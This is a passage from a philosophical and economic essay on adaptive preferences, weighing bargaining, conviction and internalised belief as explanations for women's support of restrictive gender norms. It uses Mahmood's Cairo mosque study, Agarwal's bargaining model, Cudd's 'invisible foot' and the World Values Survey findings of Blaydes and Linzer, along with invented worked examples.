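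In the handbook chapter *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader argues that defining adaptive preferences as autonomy deficits is especially likely to make people discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Her definition is based on flourishing instead and allows for cultural differences about what a good life is, so a woman may reason well and still form an adaptive preference.

Her charge does apply to the philosopher David Enoch's view. He argues that a preference caused by injustice has an autonomy deficit, which affects how strong the reasons against interfering are. He calls the political implications he draws very tentative. We can share some of his unease without denying that the woman's preference is her own. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) considers someone whose self-denying preferences are her own because she reports them, acts on them and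 endorses them on reflection. The post argues that it may still be wrong for another person to take what those preferences lead her to offer. By the same reasoning, we could accept that a wife's deference is her own and still object to a husband who takes advantage of it.

The philosopher David Ingram raises another difficulty. If a woman's circumstances leave her nothing better, adapting to them is rational, and it is unclear why Khader should call her preference inappropriate. If something better is available but she needs a conversation with outsiders to see it, then something seems to have been wrong with her earlier thinking after all.

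Khader could reply that the woman was missing information. A man who does not apply for a job because he wrongly believes it is filled has made a mistake, but he can still run his own life. Kabeer (2005), in *Gender equality and women's empowerment*, observes that subordinate groups are likely to accept their lot if challenging it seems impossible or would have serious consequences for them. A woman may be misinformed if she thinks change is impossible, but her fear of the consequences may be justified. The reply is less convincing if years of discouragement have stopped her from wondering whether things could be different, because telling her about a new option may not be enough.

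### Learning to be shy

Narayan and Khader both answer the charge that women are deceived by pointing to their good reasons for what they do, many of which concern security, reputation or convenience. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood thought such explanations could also misdescribe women. From 1995 to 1997 she studied a movement in Cairo whose members met in mosques to teach one another Islamic scripture and how to live by it. In *Politics of Piety* (2004), she reports that by 1995 nearly every neighbourhood in the city of eleven million had religious lessons for women. Each lesson drew between ten and five hundred women, and attendees came from a range of social backgrounds.

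The participants tried to become more modest, humble and persevering, and they studied a tradition that often treats submission to men as part of submission to God. Poverty and isolation do not explain the movement well. Mahmood thinks women's wider access to education and paid work helped make it possible, and she notes that Islamist movements in several countries have wide support among middle- and upper-income women.

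Her earlier article, *Feminist Theory, Embodiment, and the Docile Agent* (2001), describes four friends, all lower-middle-class working women in their mid- to late thirties. None came from a devout family, and some had struggled against their relatives to become devout. One, Amal, was outspoken and confident, and used to think it hypocritical to act shy when she did not feel shy. Then she read a verse of the Quran about a woman who walks shyly towards Moses, and realised that shyness was one of the good deeds. She decided to create it in herself by acting shy, and found that the feeling eventually "imprints itself on your inside".

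Her friend Nama compared this to wearing the veil. At first a woman is embarrassed by it because people say she looks older and will never find a husband. She must wear it anyway because God commands it, Nama said, and in time she feels uncomfortable without it.

Mahmood compares such women to a pianist who submits to a teacher and to years of sometimes painful practice to play well. The pianist is docile in the old sense of "teachable", and through her docility she gains an ability she lacked before. Mahmood therefore rejects the habit of looking for women's agency only where they resist people with power over them. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) disputes a similar assumption among philosophers, that women naturally move away from subordination unless something imposed on them prevents it.

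Her criticism applies directly to the strategic reading when she discusses why so many educated women in Egyptian cities took up the veil from the 1980s. Some scholars suggested that it protected women from harassment on public transport or saved working women money on clothes. Others saw it as a protest against Western values or the commercial use of women's bodies. Many of the women talked about modesty and piety, but the scholars paid little attention to this. Mahmood includes "utilitarian strategy" among the motives that analysts have substituted for the women's own. She could make the same objection to Kandiyoti's suggestion that working women veil to show that they still deserve protection.

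Mahmood does not ask scholars to accept whatever people tell them. She has little doubt that the rule about veiling rests on an entrenched logic of gender inequality, and she grants that scholars could study the mosque movement for its effects on male domination. But she thinks such a study would pay too little attention to what the women wanted.

A defender of the bargain reading can accept much of this. Kandiyoti's explanation was meant for women who depend on men's support. If a woman's relatives oppose her piety, she is probably not being pious to keep their protection. Nussbaum describes a similar case, Hamida Khala, an educated Indian woman who chose moderate seclusion and modest covering although her husband at first protested. The defender can say that some women endorse restrictive norms as part of a bargain and others out of conviction, and that we can partly distinguish them by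 whether they depend on people who demand compliance. This limits the bargain reading but makes it easier to test.

The defender would be wrong to count closeness to God as the mosque women's reward, because every sincere believer would then be bargaining, and the word would no longer distinguish Amal from a lacemaker who stays at home to keep her claim on her sons. Counting it this way would also misrepresent Nama, who treats God's command as a reason in itself. The respect of other devout women is a more ordinary reward, and a researcher could reasonably ask how much it matters to the mosque women.

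Amal's way of becoming shy creates a harder problem for the defender. She acted shy in order to become shy, and came to feel it. A young wife who acts deferential to please her mother-in-law may change in the same way without intending to. After ten years, both women may feel uneasy speaking up in company, and neither would be pretending. A researcher who first meets them then may not be able to tell that Amal set out to acquire a virtue and the wife to keep the peace. If bargains can produce convictions, evidence that a woman sincerely holds a norm does not show that she never bargained.

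Mahmood's evidence is also limited, because women who spend their free time studying scripture are among the most likely in Cairo to veil for religious reasons. She calls the four friends "virtuosos of piety", and their sincerity is weak evidence of why a typist on the same bus covers her hair. The mosque participants themselves often argued that women who veil for symbolic reasons, such as to mark the region's identity, have badly misunderstood the command to veil. Adil Hussein, a leader of Egypt's Islamist Labor Party, defended the veil partly on those grounds, comparing it to the Indian sari.

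### The loan and the good name

Some women act out a subordination they do not accept. Ingram finds them among borrowers of microcredit, small loans to poor people, most of them women. Supporters hoped that a woman with her own business would depend less on her husband and so defer to him less, but some borrowers still defer. Khader calls this puzzle the "self-subordination social recognition paradox". A woman may gain standing in her community by subordinating herself, even though the loan was supposed to make this unnecessary.

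Loans may also change a woman's position less than their supporters hoped. Sylvia Chant found that when women earn an income, men often spend more on themselves and contribute less to the household (cited in Khader 2018, *Some Thoughts About Women's Empowerment*). The mother then has to pay the school fees, for example, and is in no better position to bargain than before. Loans are also expensive. Ingram reports that borrowers usually have to repay within a year at an average annual rate of 37%, and that members of a borrowing group guarantee one another's debts.

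A borrower therefore still needs other people's goodwill, including other women's. Guérin, Kumar and Agier, in *Microfinance and Women's Empowerment*, drew on testimonies from women in rural southern India, where people regard dependence on men as natural. They found that women constantly position themselves between their kin and their neighbours, and that relationships between women affect how they use credit. If a borrower defers to her husband because her neighbours and fellow borrowers would otherwise think badly of her, she is bargaining in the ordinary sense.

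Ingram describes a borrower who wants both the independence that the loan offers and the approval that an obedient wife enjoys, so she pretends to be more submissive than she is. He thinks neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains her satisfactorily. Nussbaum's account of unnoticed adaptation does not fit, because the borrower knows she is pretending. Baber would say she is choosing rationally from limited options, but Ingram thinks this misses her inner conflict, because she cares about both kinds of standing and they require her to act in incompatible ways.

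To describe the conflict, he uses recognition theory, which the German philosopher Axel Honneth developed from Hegel. According to this theory, people need love, respect and esteem from others to have a secure sense of who they are. The borrower's community esteems her as a submissive wife, while the lender treats her as an independent person who can sign a contract. Ingram thinks this gives her an identity crisis. He also fears that if she pretends for years, even after her constraints have eased, she may no longer be able to tell her performance from real submission. Unlike Amal, who hoped that acting shy would make her shy, this borrower would become submissive without having wanted to.

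Ingram may overestimate how much the pretence troubles such women. Many people behave differently with their in-laws than with their colleagues without any crisis, and a Pirzada woman who deceives her husband to see a film may simply enjoy the film. Ingram accepts that only empirical research can determine whether women in developing countries submit because they lack recognition, money or both. He suggests that a borrower who wants to assert her independence will usually need the support of like-minded women. If he is right about the strain, she should be relieved to stop pretending when she is with them.

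Martin uses the term "thwarted autonomy" for another kind of mixed case, in which a woman seeks independence in a way that reinforces her subordination. Her example is an American university student who performed in abusive pornography and said it had given her back her agency. The student was not bargaining, since she did not describe accepting the submissive role in exchange for something else. She did not think women ought to be submissive either, because the values she cited were strength, control and independence. In Martin's view, her culture offered her poor ways to express those values. A woman who defends the veil as a source of independence might be a milder case, although the Pirzada woman on her way to the cinema would have good reason to disagree.

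### How onlookers judge a woman who stays

The scholars who disagree about these women are judging them from outside. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2024) asked lay people to judge a case that philosophers often discuss, that of a woman who endures domestic violence. Participants were asked whether her attitude was adaptive, rational, free and in keeping with her identity, what she ought to do, and who was to blame. The researchers also varied the cultural setting of the story.

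Participants often thought the woman had adapted to her situation, but they still tended to see her attitude as rational, free and an expression of who she was. The cultural setting had no effect on their answers, but gender and political orientation did. The researchers also found some tendency to blame the victim.

These answers support Khader on one point. People can think that a woman has adapted to bad conditions without concluding that she cannot reason or decide for herself. A survey of onlookers cannot settle whether any real woman in her position is choosing freely. The absence of a cultural effect is only mild evidence against Narayan's suspicion that people imagine women in other cultures as dupes, because it comes from a single story and some participants may have been careful not to seem prejudiced. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political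 Philosophy*, say that the limitations of such stories and surveys have increased interest in other methods, including ones that let participants explain themselves in more detail.

Anyone who wants to emphasise women's agency should worry about the tendency to blame. A reader who decides that the wife is free may then hold her responsible for the violence, or at least for staying. Yet staying may be rational only because leaving would be dangerous or would make her destitute, and she is responsible for neither.

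One of Nussbaum's cases shows how much depends on details that a short story leaves out. Vasanti, an Indian woman with an abusive husband, once thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of women's lot, something that came with depending on a man and moving into his home. Nussbaum stresses that Vasanti had no idea at the time that he was violating her rights. But Vasanti was right that she depended on him, and she seems to have held her view of abuse most firmly while she still expected to have children. She later changed her mind, and her confidence grew as she paid off a loan from SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women. An organisation like this can give women new ideas as well as money, so she may have discovered that she had rights, or found that she no longer had to put up with him, or both.

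### Judging a single case

Imagine that Salma, a married woman of forty with a sixteen-year-old daughter, tells a researcher in front of her mother-in-law that a good wife obeys her husband and does not go out alone. The researcher could ask her again in private, ask what she wants for her daughter, and ask what she would do if she had a secure income and nobody thought less of her for going out.

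| If Salma is mainly... | In private, she would probably say | For her daughter, she would want | With a secure income and reputation, she would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | That she disagrees with the rule and is afraid of her husband | A life without the rule | Ignore the rule, if he could no longer hurt her |
| Acting on an internalised belief | That decent women obey, and that she has never thought about it much | The same rule, even if the girl could do without it | Keep to the rule |
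| Holding an adaptive preference | That she never much wanted to go out | Perhaps the same quiet life | Stay at home at first, and perhaps change her mind later |
| Bargaining | That she needs her in-laws' house and goodwill | Whatever would make the girl most secure | Relax the rule or drop it |
| Convinced after reflection | Why she thinks the rule is right, and how she answers its critics | The same way of life, for the same reasons | Keep to the rule |

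The private answer is most useful if Salma has nothing to gain from the researcher and no reason to fear that her words will reach the family. Khader warns that oppressed people often have reason to fear speaking up, and may lack language that describes their experience well. Salma might also give an educated visitor practical reasons because she expects the visitor to look down on religious ones. If she says that God requires obedience, the researcher should not assume that she is hiding another reason, but could ask how she answers Muslims who disagree. A considered reply would suggest conviction rather than unexamined belief, though a shy or tired woman may have convictions that she doesn't feel like defending to a stranger.

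Salma's hopes for her daughter are informative because wishing the girl a different life is less risky for Salma than changing her own. But if only obedient girls in their town make good marriages, a mother may teach her daughter to obey whether she believes in the rule or is bargaining. The researcher should therefore ask whether Salma would still want her daughter to ask a husband's permission to go out if the girl could become a nurse and support herself. A yes would be hard to explain as a bargain on the girl's behalf, but it might still be part of Salma's own bargain if neighbours would judge the whole family by the daughter's conduct.

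Salma's answer about a secure income is only a prediction. Her behaviour once she has one is better evidence, but it can also mislead. If she stays at home for the first year, she may have stopped wanting to go out, or she may doubt that the money will last. A woman who has seen other schemes end would be sensible to wait before offending her mother-in-law.

The answers may also support different descriptions. Salma might say in private that God asks wives to obey, hope that her daughter becomes a nurse, and admit that she would visit her sister more often if her mother-in-law were not watching. Her practical concerns are no reason to dismiss her religious belief, and the belief does not show that she accepts every restriction. She probably believes that wives should obey and also limits her visits to her sister to keep the peace.

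## Working out whether support is a rational choice

If Salma is bargaining, she should relax the rule once she has a secure income. To work out how much income that would take, we have to compare what she gets by supporting the norm with what she would get by refusing. Economists make such comparisons by giving each outcome a number for how good it would be for the person, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results for each option. A choice is rational in this narrow sense if no other option open to her has a higher total. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

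### How a better wage can change an endorsement

Farida is twenty and unmarried. If she says that wives should obey, and lives accordingly, she can count on a secure marriage, which she values at 100. Obeying lowers that value by 30, so professing the norm is worth 70 to her. If she refuses, she can live on a wage she values at 40, and she has a 20% chance of an equally secure marriage to a man who does not ask for obedience. That chance is worth 20, so refusing is worth 60 in total, and Farida does better by professing the norm even though she dislikes it.

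Then a factory opens and the wage rises to 60. Refusing is now worth 80 and professing is still worth 70, so Farida stops saying that wives should obey. She minds the restriction and wants a secure marriage as much as she did before. But a pollster who interviewed her before and after would probably report that her values had become more liberal.

Farida would switch at any wage above 50. She would also switch at the old wage of 40 if her chance of a secure marriage without obedience rose above 30%, for instance because young men in the town had become less strict.

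We can add conviction to the same sum. Maryam has Farida's prospects but believes that God requires wives to obey. She loses nothing by accepting the restriction, and guilt would subtract 40 from the value of refusing. Professing is therefore worth 100 to her, while refusing at the factory's wage is worth only 40. She would need a wage above 120 to refuse. The factory's wage is enough for Farida to refuse but not for Maryam. A large enough offer might change Maryam's choice too, but that would not prove that she had been pretending to believe.

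The calculation also treats a 20% chance of 100 as equal to a certain 20. A woman with no savings may prefer the certain 20, since four times out of five the gamble would leave her alone on a small wage. If so, she may keep professing the norm at wages well above 50.

### What a wife could live on if she left

After she marries, Farida can bargain with her husband over money, work and how much she obeys him. In *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations*, the economist Bina Agarwal (1997) describes husbands and wives as people who both gain by cooperating but disagree about how to share the gains. She rejects the older economic approach, which set such conflicts aside by treating the household as a single decision-maker with one pooled income and an altruistic head. Each spouse's share depends largely on their "fall-back position", meaning how well off they would be if cooperation failed, and a wife's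 fall-back position depends mostly on her exit option.

Suppose a couple has 100 a year while they cooperate. Alone, he would have 50 and she would have 10, so cooperation gives them an extra 40. In the simplest version of John Nash's bargaining theory, they split the extra equally, so he ends up with 70 and she with 30. Now suppose her brother promises her a home, so that she would have 30 without her husband. The extra falls to 20, and she ends up with 40. She has gained 10 without leaving her husband, and perhaps without either of them mentioning her brother's offer.

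Much real bargaining is just as silent. Agarwal observes that a man in north India rarely has to threaten to break with a sister who might claim her share of the family land, because they both know she would suffer more from the break.

For rural women, she lists eight sources of bargaining power: land and other assets, paid work, the use of village commons and forests, help from kin and patrons, help from voluntary organisations, help from the state, other people's perceptions of what a woman contributes and needs, and social norms. She puts land first in rural South Asia. During a famine, poor households sell jewellery, utensils and small animals before land. These are often all that the wife owns, while the land is usually in her husband's name. Selling them leaves her less able to live without him or contribute to the household, and men have often abandoned their wives at such times.

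A wife who earns a wage may still have no realistic way to leave her marriage if people shun divorced women. Her chances of remarriage matter too, and older women and women with children usually have worse chances than men in the same position. Norms can also keep her out of better jobs. A restrictive norm can therefore help create the poor options that make supporting it rational.

A husband may lose when his wife gets a job, even if the household becomes richer. Suppose the job would raise the couple's joint income from 100 to 110, and raise what she could live on alone from 10 to 40. If he could live on 50 alone and they split the gains from cooperation equally, those gains would fall from 40 to 20, and his share of the joint income would fall from 70 to 60. The economist Nancy Folbre gives this as a reason why husbands may be reluctant to let their wives earn, in *Cooperation & Conflict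 in the Patriarchal Labyrinth* (2020). It would also be a reason for them to favour seclusion.

Violence also weakens a wife's position. Folbre points out that when some men beat their wives, all women have more reason to value and depend on a man who does not. But a wife who would never leave still has some power, because she can do her work badly, a strategy Folbre calls "burnt toast". Divorce is also hardly a believable threat in a small quarrel, so the economists Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak assume that couples who can't agree retreat into separate spheres, where each spouse does what custom assigns to husbands or wives.

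Wives in weak positions often resist in secret. Women in Bangladeshi villages told researchers about others who stored rice in a neighbour's house, or had a neighbour raise a goat for them, so that their husbands would not know. Coir workers in Sri Lanka hid money in several places, so that a woman who was beaten could reveal one hiding place and seem to have handed over everything. Agarwal uses these cases against Sen's view that deprived women tend to accept the legitimacy of an unequal order, and concludes that "compliance need not imply complicity". She allows that women may sincerely believe some of the norms, such as that child care is their job, while resisting others. The cases are good evidence that obedient behaviour can hide dissent, but not of how common this is.

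### Impressing in-laws and holding men to their duties

Farida's 70 combines several motives for supporting a norm. She may want to impress suitors and their parents, or she may want the norm to keep obliging men to provide for their wives. An older woman may enforce it to protect a position she has already made sacrifices to gain. Different things would strengthen or weaken each motive.

Economists call an act a signal if it reveals something about a person that others cannot observe directly. A signal is convincing only if sending it would be harder for someone who lacked the quality. Anyone can say that wives should obey, so a careful mother-in-law will pay more attention to years of modest dress. *Veiling* (Carvalho 2013) models the veil as a commitment that limits a woman's temptation to break religious norms. Because her community can rely on this commitment, she can take a job outside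 the home and keep her reputation.

In *Why Veil?*, the economist Naila Shofia (2026) tested this idea in Indonesia. To measure veiling without relying on survey answers, she had about a quarter of a million photographs from public high school registers coded by hand, covering more than two decades. Comparing districts would not show whether jobs cause veiling, since the same local changes might lead to both, so she used changes in world demand for Indonesian products. When foreigners buy more from a district whose industries employ mostly women, women there get more jobs for reasons that have little to do with local religion.

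Each additional percentage point of young women in formal jobs raised veiling by 2.3 to 2.6 points. Informal work, which women often do at home, had no such effect, and neither did booms in industries that employ mainly men. The effect was more than twice as large in districts with below-median gender segregation, where women are more likely to work beside unrelated men. These results fit the idea that women veil to protect their reputations at work and fit poorly with the idea that richer families become more devout.

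The finding seems to contradict Farida's case, in which a better wage led her to abandon the norm. But Farida had to choose between the wage and a good reputation. Suppose she can also work in a veil, which costs her 10 and raises her chance of a secure marriage from 20% to 35%.

| Farida's options | Value at a wage of 40 | Value at a wage of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and profess obedience | 70 | 70 |
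| Work without a veil | 60 | 80 |
| Work in a veil | 65 | 85 |

She stays at home at the lower wage, and goes to work in a veil at the higher one. So we cannot predict how a better job will affect support for a norm unless we know whether following the norm keeps a woman out of the job or helps her take it. A better job may also strengthen support for one norm and weaken it for another, since a woman who starts wearing a veil to work in a factory may well stop saying that wives should obey.

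Shofia measured what girls wore, not what they thought was right, and the girls in the photographs were still at school. It may have been their parents who were thinking about a respectable job. Another study, summarised by The Society Pages (2017), measured both behaviour and attitudes, matching women who had a child with similar women who had none. The mothers were more likely to veil, and the likelihood rose with each additional child. Women whose first child was a boy were also more likely to veil than those whose first was a girl. But the mothers did not differ from the childless women in prayer, fasting or views about women's role in the home. If motherhood had made these women more traditional, their attitudes should have changed along with their dress.

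A woman who follows a norm to signal her modesty has no reason to want other women to follow it, because her modesty stands out more if they don't. But a woman who supports a norm because it binds men, like the American antifeminists Kandiyoti discussed, wants everybody to keep it. Folbre adds that the decline of the "shotgun marriage", which made a man marry a woman he had made pregnant, contributed to a rise in the share of American families that women maintain alone. Blaydes and Linzer (2011) observe in *The Political Economy of Women's Support for Fundamentalist Islam* that women look to either marriage or employment for financial security, so the wish to bind men should matter most to women with poor job prospects.

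This motive can lead a woman to support one thing politically and do another in her private life. Suppose men become less reliable, so that a marriage is worth 70 to Farida instead of 100. Professing obedience is now worth 40, while refusing, at the original wage of 40, is worth 54. She does better by going out to work, yet she has more reason than before to vote for a party that promises to hold husbands to their duties. Her single vote will hardly change how husbands behave, but she gives up almost nothing by casting it.

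### The same bargain at twenty and at forty

We can also put numbers on Kandiyoti's account of the bride who becomes a mother-in-law. Suppose a bride loses 10 units a year for 20 years by submitting to her husband's family, compared with the life she could otherwise have had. For the next 20 years she gains 25 units a year because she has daughters-in-law to command. If we simply add up the years, she comes out 300 units ahead.

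But most people value a benefit less if they have to wait for it, so economists discount future benefits. At a rate of 5% a year, 1.05 next year counts the same as 1 today. A benefit of 1 at the end of each year for 20 years is then worth (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) / 0.05 today, or about 12.46.

- Her losses come to 10 × 12.46, or about 125, on her wedding day.
- Her gains will be worth 25 × 12.46, or about 312, when they are about to begin. Seen from the wedding day they are 20 years away, so we divide by 1.05²⁰ and get about 117.
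- The whole arrangement is worth about −7 to the bride and about +312 to the same woman 20 years later.

A bride who had a choice would narrowly turn this arrangement down, but at forty she would fight to keep it. Her preferences are the same, but by then the bad years are behind her and the good ones are about to start. The reversal happens within the first year, when the rest of the arrangement is already worth about +2 to her. After ten years it is worth about +114.

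On these numbers, a reform that freed young wives from their mothers-in-law would leave a new bride 7 better off and her mother-in-law 312 worse off. We would expect older women to oppose it much more strongly than brides supported it.

The bride's −7 is sensitive to the assumptions. At a discount rate of 4%, it becomes +19. At the original 5%, it falls to about −37 if she has a one-in-four chance of never having a surviving son, and so never receiving the later benefits. The older woman's +312 is much less sensitive, since she already has her sons.

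The 312 includes only benefits still to come, not her past suffering. A woman who makes her daughter-in-law obey because "I had to" is giving a different reason, perhaps resentment or a sense of fairness. We can tell the reasons apart by looking at a widow whose sons have died or moved away. She suffered the same way but has nothing left to protect, so if she is purely strategic, she should care much less about what other people's daughters-in-law do.

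In Ipsos's 29-country survey, Baby Boomer women were the least likely to say that a wife should obey her husband, which is not the pattern we would expect from this example. But few of those women ever had authority over a daughter-in-law, so the survey is hardly a test of it.

### Why one woman cannot change the terms

Farida's chance of a secure marriage without obedience is only 20% because other women obey, and a man who can easily find an obedient wife has little reason to marry her. If all the women in her town refused, men who wanted wives would have to give up asking for obedience, and each woman might have both the marriage and the wage, worth 140. But while the others profess the norm, a woman who refuses alone gets 60 instead of 70. Professing is therefore each woman's best reply to what the others do, so they all stay at 70.

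How hard it is to escape depends on whether a woman would gain by going back to professing obedience after all the women had stopped. In the example, she would get 70 instead of 140, so nobody would want to, and a joint pledge might be enough to free them. But suppose that the only obedient woman in town could attract a rich husband worth 200. She would get 170 after subtracting 30 for the restriction, so every woman would be tempted to break the pledge.

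Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2021), in *A Signal to End Child Marriage*, describe a similar trap in a model they developed for Bangladesh. Grooms prefer a type of bride they cannot fully identify, and girls of that type gain less than others from delaying marriage. A girl who waits therefore risks being taken for the less preferred type, so families may all marry their daughters early even when everyone would benefit from delay.

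Ann Cudd (1994), in *Oppression by Choice*, shows how such a trap could work in the United States without any belief that women belong at home. Larry and Lisa have equal talents, education and experience. They plan to have children and think one parent, of either sex, should specialise in looking after them. But women earned only about 64% as much as men at the time, by Cudd's figure, so if the couple wants the highest family income, Lisa should stay at home.

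As the years pass, Larry's earning power grows and Lisa's declines, so she would lose more than he would if they separated. He can use this to demand more leisure, or to insist that she give up a job whenever a child is ill. Employers see many women making Lisa's choice and conclude that women are less likely to stay in their jobs. They therefore train and promote women less, which preserves the wage gap that led Lisa to stay at home. One woman who chose differently would not change what employers expect. Cudd calls the result an "invisible foot", because choices that are sensible for each woman keep women's position low.

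Cudd rejects the objection that Larry and Lisa brought this on themselves by believing that one parent should specialise, because Larry holds the same belief and does not suffer the same disadvantage. She accepts that false consciousness plays a part in women's oppression, but argues that we do not need it to explain Lisa's choice, because any rational person in her circumstances would make the same one.

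Cudd wrote the article against the view that people cannot be oppressed by conditions that result from their own choices. She argues that a choice can be rational and still coerced. On her definition, an institution is coercive if it unfairly limits the choices of one group relative to others, even if everyone is free to say no. Her example is a marriage market in which only men may propose. Suppose Adam prefers Xenia and Ben prefers Yasmin, while Xenia prefers Ben and Yasmin prefers Adam, and all four would rather marry than stay single. If the men propose, each gets his first choice, and each woman accepts her second because the man she prefers never asks. If the women proposed, each woman would get her first choice and each man his second.

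Lisa stays at home, but she has no need in the example to say that women should. She might say it later. After fifteen years without a wage, a husband's duty to support his wife may be the most valuable thing she has, and she may dislike hearing that wives ought to earn their own living.

Women have sometimes loosened a norm by acting together. Agarwal describes groups organised by BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, whose members earned money and began to question purdah. Some noticed that a rich woman could spend days in town on a court case without breaking purdah, while village leaders condemned a poor woman who went to a meeting for one day. Members said their neighbours stopped speaking ill of them and their husbands became less violent. One reason they gave for ignoring the mullahs was that the mullahs did not give them "even a quarter kilo of rice". These women had both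 a group and an income, so we cannot tell how much either would have achieved alone.

Philosophers disagree about how much such traps explain. *Ideology Critique and Game Theory* reports that Joseph Heath, Michael Rosen and others think many bad arrangements we might blame on ideology persist because individuals cannot solve a collective action problem. *Ideology vs. Collective Action* recommends deciding case by case, which seems right for restrictive norms. A trap explains well why a woman follows a norm she doesn't believe in, but not why she defends it when nobody who matters to her is listening.

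### What the numbers leave open

Farida's endorsement was worth making because it could get her a husband, which answering an anonymous survey can't do. She may still endorse the norm in a survey because she doesn't trust the promise of anonymity, or because she repeats from habit what she says at home. If she supports the norm because it binds men, she may be giving her honest opinion about what kind of society would be best for women like her. But none of these reasons is part of the calculation, and a woman who cared only about the rewards in it would have no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

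In *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, the philosopher Brian Kogelmann (2024) asks why oppressed people would accept ideas that serve their rulers when better ideas are available. He points out that escaping persecution or winning favour is only a reason to pretend to believe. But sincere belief can also benefit people, because it lets them keep a good opinion of themselves despite their oppression and motivates them to do as well as they can within its limits. A wife who believes that obedience is noble may be happier, and better at obeying, than one who obeys resentfully, and she would tell a pollster the same thing she tells her mother-in-law.

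This would explain anonymous endorsements, but it makes strategy much harder to tell from internalised belief. People cannot usually decide to believe something because it would be useful, so the wife would have to come to her belief without noticing why. Seeing whether her belief changed once she had a better option, such as a good job, would still help to tell the two apart, but even a belief she held only because it was useful might fade slowly.

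The worked examples also assume that women know what their options are worth. Folbre thinks they often do not. She compares women's situation to a labyrinth with misleading signposts, where people who cannot see what lies ahead tend to avoid risk and follow precedent. If Farida has never met a woman who lives on a factory wage, she may guess that such a life is worth 45 when it is worth 60, and go on professing obedience. Her choice is rational given what she believes, but it is a mistake, and one conversation with a factory worker might correct it.

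A more basic worry is that we can make any behaviour look rational by choosing the numbers afterwards. If Farida professes the norm, we put the burden of the restriction at 30. If she refuses at the same wage, we say it must be 50. Agarwal gives a real case where this is a danger. A generation ago, women in Bangladeshi villages gave up their land rights to their brothers, and more and more of their daughters now assert theirs. Agarwal suggests that self-interest could explain the mothers' choice, which looks altruistic, as well as the daughters', because brothers used to support their sisters reliably and now often don't. She may well be right, but if the daughters had also given up their land, someone could have said that they needed their brothers more than ever in hard times.

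Critics are right that nothing could refute the strategic reading when people use it like this. To make it testable, its proponents need to say in advance which women will respond to a change, and how, and to make a prediction that rival explanations do not share. In Agarwal's case, sisters whose brothers are still reliable should claim their land less often than sisters with equally traditional views whose brothers are not. If the two groups claimed it equally often, that would count against her explanation.

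## Checking the strategic reading against surveys

Surveys allow a rougher test of the strategic reading than comparing Agarwal's sisters would, but they let researchers compare thousands of women with different prospects. If women endorse restrictive norms as part of a bargain, support should be highest among those who could earn least on their own. A woman's own chance of a job should matter more than her family's wealth, because even a rich man's wife may have no way of making a living.

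If women's support for a restrictive norm is strategic, it should also be strongest for the parts of the norm that benefit them. A wife who lives on her husband's wage has a reason to agree that men deserve the first claim on scarce jobs, but much less reason to agree that he is allowed to beat her.

Internalised belief does not predict either pattern. If two sisters from the same strict home simply absorbed their parents' views, they should still agree about obedience ten years later, even if only one of them has found a good job. They should also accept the views that harm them along with those that help them, unless their parents taught some more firmly than others. Parents may well do that, so selective acceptance is weaker evidence of bargaining than a link between women's views and their job prospects.

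### Women without jobs in eighteen countries

In 2008, Blaydes and Linzer tested the link between women's conservative beliefs and their job prospects. They argue that conservative beliefs help a woman find a husband and, through him, financial security. They quote a Muslim man who said that men with reservations about female circumcision would still marry a circumcised woman, but men who think it necessary would not marry an uncircumcised one. They think conservative beliefs in general work the same way, because many suitors require them and the rest accept them. A woman who needs a husband therefore loses little by holding them, while a woman who can support herself has less need to please the strictest suitors.

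Blaydes and Linzer used data from the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions. Their sample was more than 21,000 Muslims in 18 countries, nearly all interviewed from 2000 to 2002. The countries included Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey, as well as India, Singapore and Uganda, where Muslims are a minority. Sixteen questions covered gender norms, political Islam and personal religiosity.

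Blaydes and Linzer used a latent class model, which looks for groups of people who tend to answer in the same way, instead of deciding in advance which answers make someone a fundamentalist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two equally large groups and two statements, one about wives obeying and one about religious leaders influencing the government. Members of the first group have an 80% chance of agreeing with the obedience statement and a 70% chance of agreeing with the one on religious leaders. In the second group, the chances are 30% and 20%.

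- A woman who agrees with both statements gives an answer that has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 in the first group and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in the second. The chance that she belongs to the first group is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%.
- A woman who agrees only about obedience gives an answer that has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in the first group and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 in the second. She could equally well belong to either.

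In a real analysis nobody knows these percentages beforehand, so the computer searches for the ones that best reproduce everyone's answers. The model here also lets a person's chance of belonging to a group depend on their sex, education, employment and social class. If 60% of jobless women belonged to the first group, a jobless woman who agreed only about obedience would have a 60% chance of belonging to it.

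About a third of the sample fell into the group that Blaydes and Linzer call fundamentalist. Among women, having no job predicted membership of this group better than social class did. Blaydes and Linzer also found that fundamentalism was most common among women in poor countries and in countries where men earn much more than women.

These findings fit the strategic reading, and the comparison with social class is the most useful part. If women turned to fundamentalism because their families were poor, or because lower-class parents taught it to them, class should have predicted it better than joblessness did. But the fundamentalist group is defined by piety and politics as well as gender norms. A woman at home all day might have more time for prayer and religious lessons, in which case the link with joblessness would be little help in explaining why she thinks wives should obey.

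Blaydes and Linzer also found a small but influential class of fundamentalist women whom their theory does not explain. These women are highly educated, so poor job prospects are unlikely to be the reason for their views. Blaydes and Linzer suggest looking at other motives, such as opposition to authoritarian governments or to globalisation. Some of these women may resemble Mahmood's mosque participants, who studied scripture and could defend what they believed. Job prospects may therefore explain how common support for restrictive norms is among women with little schooling, but almost nothing about its most articulate defenders.

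### Which came first

Women without jobs could be more likely to believe that wives belong at home even if no woman bargained. Suppose half of the 100 women in a town firmly hold this belief, and only 5 of these 50 believers have jobs, compared with 25 of the other 50. Then 45 of the 70 women without jobs are believers (64%), compared with 5 of the 30 women with jobs (17%). Joblessness predicts the belief in this town only because believers stay out of work. They are like Maryam, whose conviction would keep her at home at any wage she is likely to be offered. Farida, who professes obedience because the wage is low, would give the same survey answers as Maryam.

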